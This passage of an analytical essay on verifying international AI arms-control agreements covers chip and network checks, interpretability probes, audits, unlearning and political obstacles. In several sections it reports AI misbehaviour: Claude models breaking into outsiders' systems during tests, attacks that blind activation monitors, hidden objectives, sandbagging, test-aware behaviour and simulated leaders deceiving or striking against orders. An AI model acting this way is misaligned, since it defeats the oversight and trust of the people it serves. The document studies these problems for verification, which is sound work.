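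There is a precedent in missiles and space launchers, which came to look different after the 1960s for reasons unrelated to arms control. Military planners moved missiles into silos so that they could survive an attack, while civilian space agencies, which wanted to lift heavy loads, kept their liquid-fueled rockets above ground.

The precedent supports some parts of the proposal better than others. A state that disguised its missiles as space launchers would have had to take them out of their silos, which would have made them easier to destroy. A watermark gives its owner no comparable benefit, so a state that leaves it out loses nothing unless somebody notices. Separate networks are closer to the precedent, because armed forces already isolate their most secret systems for their own protection. But armed forces also want the latest commercial models, which pushes them toward the same chips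 and software everyone else uses.

The obvious objection is that a state that cheats will leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states will be tempted to cheat. They say the temptation might be small enough for the scheme to work if any secret lead is brief and doesn't give a state a large advantage it can use quickly, and if the rules don't expose companies' secrets. The scheme would fail if one more year of secret work could produce a decisive weapon.

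How strongly a missing mark suggests cheating depends on how often legitimate systems lack one. Suppose 95% of civilian systems carry no mark, because marking is optional for them, and secret military systems never carry one. An inspector who finds an unmarked system learns almost nothing, because a secret military system is only about 1.05 times as likely to be unmarked as a civilian one.

A missing mark becomes strong evidence that a system is illicit if every permitted system must carry one, as every car on the road must have a number plate. Suppose that all illicit systems lack the mark, but only 1% of honest ones do, through carelessness or damage. An illicit system is then 100 times as likely to be unmarked as an honest one. Even so, if only one system in 1,000 is illicit, about 9% of the unmarked ones will be, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A treaty could also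 make the missing mark itself a violation, so that nobody would have to prove what the system was for. Similarly, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was a violation because of where it stood.

Inspectors can apply such a rule only where they can recognize the things that need marks, such as missile guidance computers or the models in a declared data center. The marks must also be hard to copy, because a cheat could otherwise put a civilian mark on a military system, which would mislead inspectors more than no mark.

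Designers could also build a visible difference into the weapon. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes dividing a weapon's systems into closed and open zones. Inspectors would never see inside the closed zones and would assume that AI might control them. The firing mechanism would be in an open zone, where inspectors could trace the source of its commands. If the order to fire could come only from a person, the weapon would pass. Inspectors could then keep a hash of the approved code to detect later changes. This would help enforce a rule that a human must approve each attack, but an invader's weapons could pass as easily as a defender's.

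### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways states could check compliance with rules on large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Features built into AI chips** | Chips sign records of their own work | Hardware flaws are hard to repair, and a state may not trust the manufacturer |
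| **Network taps** | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work and recompute samples | Estimates are rough, and the analysis needs a secure set of computers |
| **Whistleblower programs** | Employees report violations | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
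| **Interviews** | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but turning those answers into devices that can survive an attack would take much more work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise lists protection against tampering by states as an open problem.

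In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assess what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort. They find that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could within those five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and only "limited" later. Weapons move around, and armed forces are especially unwilling to let outsiders examine them.

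The Oxford study rates separate devices as more promising than new features inside AI chips. New chips would take several years to design and spread, while simple external devices might take only months of focused work. The study's plan also needs a neutral data center, which nobody has built. Rival states would build and guard it together, and neither could see the other's data. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 proposal, contributed to both.

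Little money has gone into solving these problems. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of them. Grants for one prominent family of devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced between $2 million and $10 million more for related hardware in 2025. American research on detecting nuclear tests received more than that each year in the early 1960s, when a dollar bought far more.

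Prototypes are starting to appear. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to fit checking equipment to two working servers with 16 advanced Nvidia chips between them. The equipment is meant to test claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. It combines signed statements from the chips with power readings and summaries of network traffic, so a cheat would have to fake several kinds of evidence that agree with one another.

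A government-funded research institute hosts the servers and will try to defeat the equipment with methods such as faked attestations, false power readings and physical tampering. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the partners have promised to publish failures as well as successes. The project is due to take 18 months. One of its targets is to estimate how much computing is done from power use, to within 10%.

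A progress report from the engineering company Amodo Design suggests that such tests are badly needed. According to Lucid, the report finds that the algorithms for recomputation have advanced significantly, but almost everything else needed for a working system has not. It rates the security of the recomputing servers, network tap installation and physical security as "not on track", and finds that nobody has begun adversarial testing of recomputation.

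Lucid also acknowledges that its system is not ready for a treaty. Nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and it can't check undeclared computers.

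## Interpretability: what a look inside a model could establish

Hardware checks can at best confirm that a data center runs a particular registered model. Before registering that model, other states would want to know what it can do and how it is likely to behave. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining a model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

### Four claims about a model

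An inspector might want to test any of four claims:

| Claim | Example | What evidence from inside the model could add |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has an ability** | It can write working attack code. | Little, because one successful test already proves it |
| **The model lacks an ability** | It can't write attack code, however somebody asks. | Signs that it can do more than its answers suggest |
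| **The model is disposed to act in a certain way** | It will never recommend a first strike. | Signs of a hidden goal, or of good behavior only during tests |
| **Somebody is using the model for a certain end** | An army is planning an invasion with it. | Only what the requests and data reveal |

Whether a use is offensive or defensive depends mostly on facts outside the model, which has only the information that its users and tools supply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. A perfect reading of their internal activity could have shown what they had concluded about their situation, but not whether they were right.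 A government could mislead its own model on purpose, for example by presenting a real list of targets as an exercise.

### Reading a concept with a probe

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A probe is a small program that reads those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed factor and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the factors by training the probe on examples that people have labeled, for instance as attacks or harmless requests. The model computes the numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

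Google has put probes into public versions of its Gemini model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were designed and tested. Very long prompts were a particular problem. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers had placed among large amounts of ordinary code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 words of an attack score 5 each and 900,000 other words score −1 each. The average is still almost exactly −1. A probe can use the highest scores instead, but then any harmless word could set off a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers settled on averaging over ten neighboring words or fragments at a time and taking the highest average.

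They compared this probe with a more expensive method, which was to ask the Gemini 2.5 Flash model directly whether a request was an attack:

| Type of request | Mistake | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
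| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model has worked into a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the probe for most requests and consulting Gemini about the 8% where the probe was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. If one request in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding, about 12% of the probe's alarms would be for real attacks.

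*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that, for Claude Sonnet 4, the mistakes of a probe of the model's internals and a separate text-only filter were more independent of each other than those of two separate text-only filters. Looking inside the model can therefore provide some independent evidence that a second filter reading the same text can't.

These probes are probably the closest that interpretability has come to what Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020, because they separate offensive requests from defensive ones. They learn the distinction as Google's experts drew it when labeling the examples. In choosing the probe's settings, Google counted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A state worried about a surprise attack might weight missed attacks more heavily.

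Google also wants its probes to work, but a state with something to hide would not. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) looked for attacks that would leave no recognizable trace inside a model. In some cases the attacks cut a monitor's detection rate from 100% to zero, while 90% of them still worked.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

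A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find. Other researchers try to discover which concepts a model uses. This is hard because each internal number usually contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognize what a feature responds to, such as a city or a programming error. A circuit is a chain of features that leads from the model's input to its output.

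In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the Texas features helped cause the original answer and didn't just accompany it.

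A circuit like this could be good evidence that a model used a piece of information in a particular answer. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A scientist can learn a lot from that quarter, but an inspector would have to worry about the rest, especially if the model's owner had helped choose the prompts.

### Searching for a hidden objective

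Audits test what a model is disposed to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, partly by examining the model's internal features. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

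Later work makes access to the weights look less important. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts to a model, particularly those that use other models to write a wide variety of prompts. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead trains a model to report its own objectives before questioning it. This doesn't require looking inside the model, but the auditor must be able to retrain it.

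The AuditBench result is encouraging for arms control because a state could answer an inspector's questions without handing over its weights. But the audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Behaviors learned from documents were easier to detect than those learned from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. In a real inspection, the model's owner would control that training. Every model in the set also has a behavior to find, so the results can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

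### Why absence is harder to show

A single working exploit proves that a model can write exploits. If the model fails to write one, it may lack the ability, the inspector may have prompted it badly, or it may be holding back.

Suppose an inspector sends a model 3,000 requests and gets no attack code. If the model had a one in 1,000 chance of writing such code each time, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the inspector can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but only for requests like those in the test. If the owner has trained the model to write attack code only after a secret phrase, the model could pass millions of these tests.

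Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared ten models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Some methods that look inside the models showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Retraining a sandbagging model on one correct example brought out its full ability. The same retraining also improved some honest models, so an inspector relying on this test would raise false alarms. Ten models and one detection team are too few to provide reliable detection rates.

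A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic has found that its models sometimes do this, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company warned that people could also instruct a model to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with malicious software that stays inactive in a test environment and acts only on a real target. Interpretability could help if researchers found a dependable internal sign that a model has recognized a test, but if the sign were missing, they still could not be sure that the model had not recognized it.

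Searching even one's own records is difficult. When Anthropic first looked for unauthorized break-ins, it scanned about 141,000 test records and found three. The scan had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. That is fairly strong evidence that there were no others, but getting it took a company that had complete access and wanted to find the answer.

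### Building a model without the ability

Removing a model's offensive capabilities would instead make it defensive by design. Developers have three main ways to do this: leave the relevant material out of the training data, train a finished model to "unlearn" it, or confine the capabilities to a part of the model that they can delete. Converting the model to offensive use would then take whatever effort is needed to restore the capabilities.

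Unlearning has usually been easy to reverse. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that limited retraining could restore 88% of a model's original accuracy, even on facts that the retraining had not covered. The methods they tested had mostly hidden the information without erasing it.

Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had rarely held up for more than a few dozen steps.

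For a state, however, even this is a low barrier. By a common rule of thumb, retraining takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so the longest test required

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

One advanced chip could do this in less than a day. The filtered models had not fully recovered by then, so full conversion would take more computing time, but the experiment can't show how much more. The filtered models could still use the missing information if somebody included it in a request or gave them a search tool.

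Another weakness of filtering is that nobody can label a huge collection of text perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, tries to deal with this by confining dangerous knowledge to a reserved group of weights. During training, examples labeled as dangerous change only those weights, which the developer later sets to zero. Dangerous examples without a label tend to affect the same weights. The researchers removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring it took seven times as many retraining steps as with a standard unlearning method. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate its answers, so that the hidden knowledge was less likely to carry over. This matched the resilience of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing.

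These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different models and subjects. But they suggest a better test than asking a model questions. Inspectors could take a copy of the model, spend an agreed amount of effort trying to restore the ability, and measure how much came back. The result would be the minimum effort needed to convert the model, which is more useful to a treaty than a claim that the ability is gone.

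Removing a capability from a model does little to stop an owner who can easily get that capability elsewhere. A government might keep an unfiltered version of the model, or download an open-weight model that already has the capability. Capability removal is therefore more promising for models that a state exports or gives to hospitals and businesses than for those its own armed forces use.

### Defense without offense

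The experiments on biology and general facts may also make the problem look easier than it is in computer security. A model can lack a particular fact about a germ and still be a good assistant in most other fields. But writing attack code takes general programming skill and an understanding of how programs fail, and defenders need both.

An early attempt at unlearning ran into this difficulty. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove hazardous security knowledge from a model with 7 billion weights. Its score on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. But its score dropped sharply on the broad test's section on basic computer security, because the method had also removed much of what a defender would want to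 know.

A model could probably keep some defensive skills if its developer removed its ability to attack, because reading logs, managing passwords and installing updates require little knowledge of how to write an exploit. But defenders also need to demonstrate flaws, and demonstrations at the highest level of the CyberDualEval scale are practically attacks already, so a developer couldn't remove the ability to attack without also removing the ability to produce those demonstrations.

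The benchmark's tasks could help measure this trade-off. If the removal succeeded, the model would produce far fewer working exploits, but its analyses would barely change. Researchers would also have to test whether the model could still write good patches, which those tasks don't cover.

### The call for AI researchers to lead

Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, are mainly concerned with what military models tend to do. They cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from twelve newer models, which sometimes deceived others or launched nuclear strikes against orders.

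These simulations used general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence about how a purpose-built military system would behave, but they show why an inspector might ask whether such a system would escalate. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead partly because nobody can yet rule out such escalation in advance.

The proposed standard that interpretability evidence should convince AI experts everywhere may be too strict. The neutron count used to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s had to satisfy only two governments, although they had at least agreed on what to count.

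Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states start by agreeing on which parts of a system owners could share for inspection, such as weights, code, training data and logs, and how to protect the secrets in them. Until states accept formal definitions of prohibited abilities, they want people to keep overseeing military systems. They also suggest limiting the computing power behind military AI alone, which would spare civilian developers. This rests on their as yet untested hypothesis that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in general ones. Inspectors would also have to tell military computing from civilian computing, a problem Vaynman and Volpe expect to be insurmountable.

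The position paper concedes that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy and that persuading the leading powers to accept it looks impossible at present. As a fallback, it recommends proceeding cautiously with AI and continuing to talk.

### How far a willing developer can reassure outsiders

Outside reviews of AI companies show what is possible when the owner cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. An inspector would test some of the same claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) was very unlikely. The company also listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

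METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

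The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These limits make the review a poor guide to how much interpretability could achieve at best. It is better evidence of how hard it is for an outsider to confirm a developer's conclusions from the developer's own account. For a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had been able to use its own measurements of what the model could do.

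More access led to a more specific judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data from Anthropic about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic removed a lot from the published findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The disclosure problem therefore arises even where nobody is preparing for war.

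Inspectors from a rival state would start in a worse position than METR, which Anthropic invited in and whose approval it wanted. Anthropic could also argue, as it does in a separate part of its report, that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into its models was low. Inspectors could not assume that about a rival's military model, since they would be looking for deliberate concealment. Any reassurance that depends on a model's limited abilities will also weaken as models improve.

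### What a rival could do with the weights

Most methods for looking inside a model require access to its weights, or at least to a computer that holds them. Giving a rival a copy of the weights would be far riskier than letting it count missiles, because the rival would then have the model itself. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. The rival could run the model without paying to develop it, and retrain it to remove any limits its owner built in.

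A rival with the model's weights can also calculate which small changes to an image or a message will mislead the model, test them in private, and save them for a war. If the owner had trained the model on military plans or intelligence reports, the rival might recover passages of those too. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, access to the weights would improve monitoring, but it would also greatly increase what the rival could expect to gain from a war or an arms race.

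The kind of secure computer proposed for hardware checks could also keep the model's weights private. This setup suits probes, which give a simple score. But a probe works only on the model it was built for, so each model would need its own, and perhaps a new one after each update. The owner would have to allow that training inside the secure computer, and the inspectors would have to supply examples of what they were looking for. If the owner saw those examples in advance, it could train the model to avoid detection.

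Audits suit the secure computer much less well, because an auditor follows up odd answers and changes plans along the way, and every new question could reveal something the owner wants to protect. An AI agent inside the computer might investigate and report only its verdict, but the researchers who ran the sandbagging contest judged in 2025 that such agents still had severe limitations and that people were better at detecting sandbagging.

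Questioning a model from outside requires less of its owner than examining its internals, and in AuditBench it was also more effective. Rivals could begin with a limited number of questions to a model that neither side considers especially valuable. They would still need attestation that the model answering the questions was the one in use.

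## Whether better tools would lead to restraint

If the research succeeds, chips will sign reliable records, secure computers will test secret models, and inspectors will usually be able to tell permitted systems from prohibited ones. Rival states will still have to want an agreement and accept its drawbacks. Better tools could make that easier or, in some cases, harder.

### When better analysis gets in the way

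Daley examines an imagined deal between the United States and China that would forbid either country from starting a training run above an agreed amount of computing without declaring it first. The declarations would give each side warning, so that neither had to prepare for the worst. The deal would not require either side to stop at any level of capability.

Inspectors would receive records of how each country used its chips. Better analysis would help them notice an undeclared run, but it would also help them work out things the deal doesn't cover. Monthly totals could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Anyone who combined these records with satellite images, hiring data and research publications might be able to guess when a new model would be ready. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could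 learn from the stored records using future AI systems.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears such guesses hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival's government then use the doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and so revives the fear of spying.

An example with invented numbers shows how an improvement could backfire. Suppose the inspected state will accept at most a 20% chance of giving away an important military secret.

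| Data and analysis | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of giving away the secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Weekly reports, old analysis** | 50% | 10% |
| **Weekly reports, better analysis** | 70% | 40% |
| **Monthly reports, better analysis** | 45% | 20% |

Once the analysis improves, weekly reports reveal too much, so the state switches to monthly ones, and the chance of catching a violation is then slightly lower than before. With other numbers the improvement would help, and Daley has no measurements to show which outcome is more likely. One reason to expect the improvement to hurt is that the inspected state can't see how good its rival's analysis is, so it has to assume the worst about what its data reveals, while the rival can count only on detection methods that it knows to work.

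Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the checks so that they produce evidence of compliance separately from other information. A technical body would state what each device could reveal beyond compliance and limit how long inspectors may keep the data. The inspected state would get records of what the inspectors had collected.

The technical body would also test how much secret information inspectors could learn by asking many yes-or-no questions. An inspector who can choose each question after seeing the last answer can halve the range of possibilities every time, so twenty answers can pick out one number from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), such as the exact number of chip-hours a project used. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance as well as restrict the answers to yes or no.

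Daley cites work that has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that leaks can be measured and reduced across a whole agreement with a hostile state. No design can limit what intelligence services learn from their own sources. Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

### Whether the obstacle is political

An article in the German-language IPG-Journal argues that a lack of political will matters more than any technical problem. Many people doubted that the United States and Russia could verify limits on nuclear weapons, but after decades of negotiation the two countries managed it by opening part of their arsenals to inspection. Other nuclear powers don't allow such inspections, presumably for political reasons, since their missiles are no harder to count.

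The article's other main example is the Chinese company Huawei. In 2018 Huawei agreed to let British security agencies examine its telecommunications equipment, and it set up a center in Brussels to make its source code available. Many European countries rejected its 5G equipment anyway.

The article also disputes the idea that nuclear technology was easy to control because its military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart. In its account, governments created much of that difference through half a century of treaties and export controls. The greater problem with AI is that governments have not agreed which uses are unacceptable.

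The best reply is that political will depends partly on the tools. Doubts about seismology gave opponents of a complete test ban some of their strongest arguments, and Coe and Vaynman's cases include states that wanted a deal but could not safely accept the inspections. Even the Huawei case is ambiguous, because reading the source code could show what the equipment did at the time but not what a later update or an order from the Chinese government might make it do. A country that turned Huawei down for this reason had a technical objection as well as a political one.

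The political argument is more convincing as a claim that governments must first want limits. Until they do, a better instrument will sit unused, as the prototype information barriers for warheads have. Once they do, the limits they can agree on depend partly on the tools available. Waiting for the politics to improve before starting the research could therefore waste a rare opportunity. AI researchers would have to work much faster than the international group of scientists who, Daley notes, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban.

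### The case that limits would harm the United States

Other critics think the United States should not want an agreement even if it could get one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would bind only one side. American law would require American companies to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies did. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping its agreements.

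Dodge and Hochberg consider verification close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section of their paper that contains this argument. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people, rather than negotiate.

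An article from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that an agreement requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. States verify agreements because they expect that others may cheat. Cheating is most dangerous when nobody notices it, and better tools would make unnoticed cheating less likely. American satellites, for example, detected the Soviet Union's forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk.

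The German example is harder to answer, because other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did too little about it. Better tools wouldn't have helped, since those governments weren't willing to act on what they already knew. A treaty on AI would need agreed penalties and a response quick enough to matter. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

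Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on verification. They report that Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Tools for tracking chips and checking who uses them would help enforce export controls as well as a treaty, so even opponents of arms control have a reason to fund some of this research.

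The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long an American lead would last and how much it would be worth. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting, decisive lead would have little reason to join even a warning agreement. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's control over key supplies at five to ten years. If a lead is brief or brings little military advantage, the United States would give up less by accepting limits. Verification tools can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of future technology.

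### How a clearer view could do harm

Being able to tell offensive from defensive systems could also encourage a build-up. If a treaty limits only offensive AI, states can build as much defensive AI as they like. This is safe only if the defensive systems are slow to convert to offensive use. A state with 10,000 approved defensive systems that each take a week to convert could have a large offensive force within a few weeks, if it had enough staff to convert many at once. Other states may have relaxed because inspectors approved every system.

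Governments already describe their own AI build-ups as defensive. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official could say the same about American models. One safeguard would be to cap the number of systems, however governments label them, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty capped interceptors.

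Published tests could also teach cheats what to hide. Albert Latter's calculation that a cavity could muffle a nuclear test was useful both to a government planning secret tests and to politicians opposed to a ban. To reduce this danger, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who pays for the work, and have independent teams repeat it. For the most sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust would publish the conclusions and the margin of uncertainty but keep the methods secret. But a state that the panel accused of cheating would find it hard to challenge a test it couldn't examine.

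The most serious danger is that a clear view of a rival's progress could provoke an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers preventive attacks on AI projects to stop a rival before it gets too far ahead. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. In the same collection, however, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals can do. If so, more openness should make war less likely.

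Either can be right, depending on what a state believes beforehand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state will attack only if it puts the probability that its rival is close to a decisive lead above 60%. It starts at 30%, so without further information it doesn't attack. Then it gets an instrument that is right 90% of the time. The chance of an alarming reading is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

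and after such a reading the state's belief rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. The instrument has raised the chance of an attack from zero to 34%, and about a fifth of those attacks would be mistakes.

If the state instead starts at 70%, it attacks unless it gets a reassuring reading. The same instrument gives one 34% of the time, which lowers the state's belief to about 21% and prevents the attack. Monitoring is therefore most dangerous when states are fairly calm and most useful when they are already very afraid.

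In an essay in the collection, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, so a nuclear power that falls behind could still deter an invasion. Leaders who accepted this would have less reason to attack. Mueller suggests that a country in the lead avoid exaggerating the military power its AI will bring, but admits that governments have less influence over such expectations than companies, which exaggerate to attract investors.

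### Rules about what states do

States could avoid some of these problems by limiting what they do with AI instead of what they possess. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* suggests that the two governments discuss AI-enabled threats to hospitals, dams, power grids and air traffic control, and the use of AI to develop and release dangerous germs. Investigators applying a rule against disabling hospitals would need to establish only that a hospital's systems had been disabled and who was responsible, not whether a model was offensive or defensive.

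Such a rule works best for acts that cause visible damage. A hacker who has secretly gained access to a power grid has not yet damaged anything, and may be there to spy or to prepare for war. A rule against damage would allow the intrusion, while a rule against preparing an attack would require investigators to judge the hacker's purpose. Rules on acts also give no early warning, and they work only if the victim can identify the attacker.

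Preparing to withstand attacks requires even less knowledge of a rival. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates rules that might prevent an AI-powered military crisis from preparations to reduce its consequences for civilians. A hospital with good backups will recover faster no matter who attacks it, and its backups don't threaten anyone.

### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can also agree to talk more and be less secretive without limiting their weapons. Such voluntary steps, called confidence-building measures, are meant to keep accidents and misunderstandings from leading to war. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) traces them to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A 1972 agreement aimed to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. Captains could follow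 it without knowing whether the other side's ships were there to attack or defend.

AI may increase the need for direct contact between governments. War on the Rocks describes how an intelligence report made up by AI nearly set off a war with China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. With a direct channel, one government can ask the other about an alarming report before acting on it.

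But the other government may lie over such a channel. A state planning an attack would also deny it, so a channel is much more useful for accidents than for surprise attacks. Traceability could help. If an AI agent had broken into a foreign network by mistake, signed records could support its owner's explanation. The records would be more convincing if both governments had already agreed which ones to share, because a refusal to share them would then be suspicious.

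Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that American and Chinese dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see some value in talking. They propose a standing dialogue on AI incidents, based partly on the two countries' experience with talks about military safety at sea. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, suggests starting with the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other nonstate groups. This is a sensible place to begin because neither government would have to limit its own forces.

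### A cartel of states and companies

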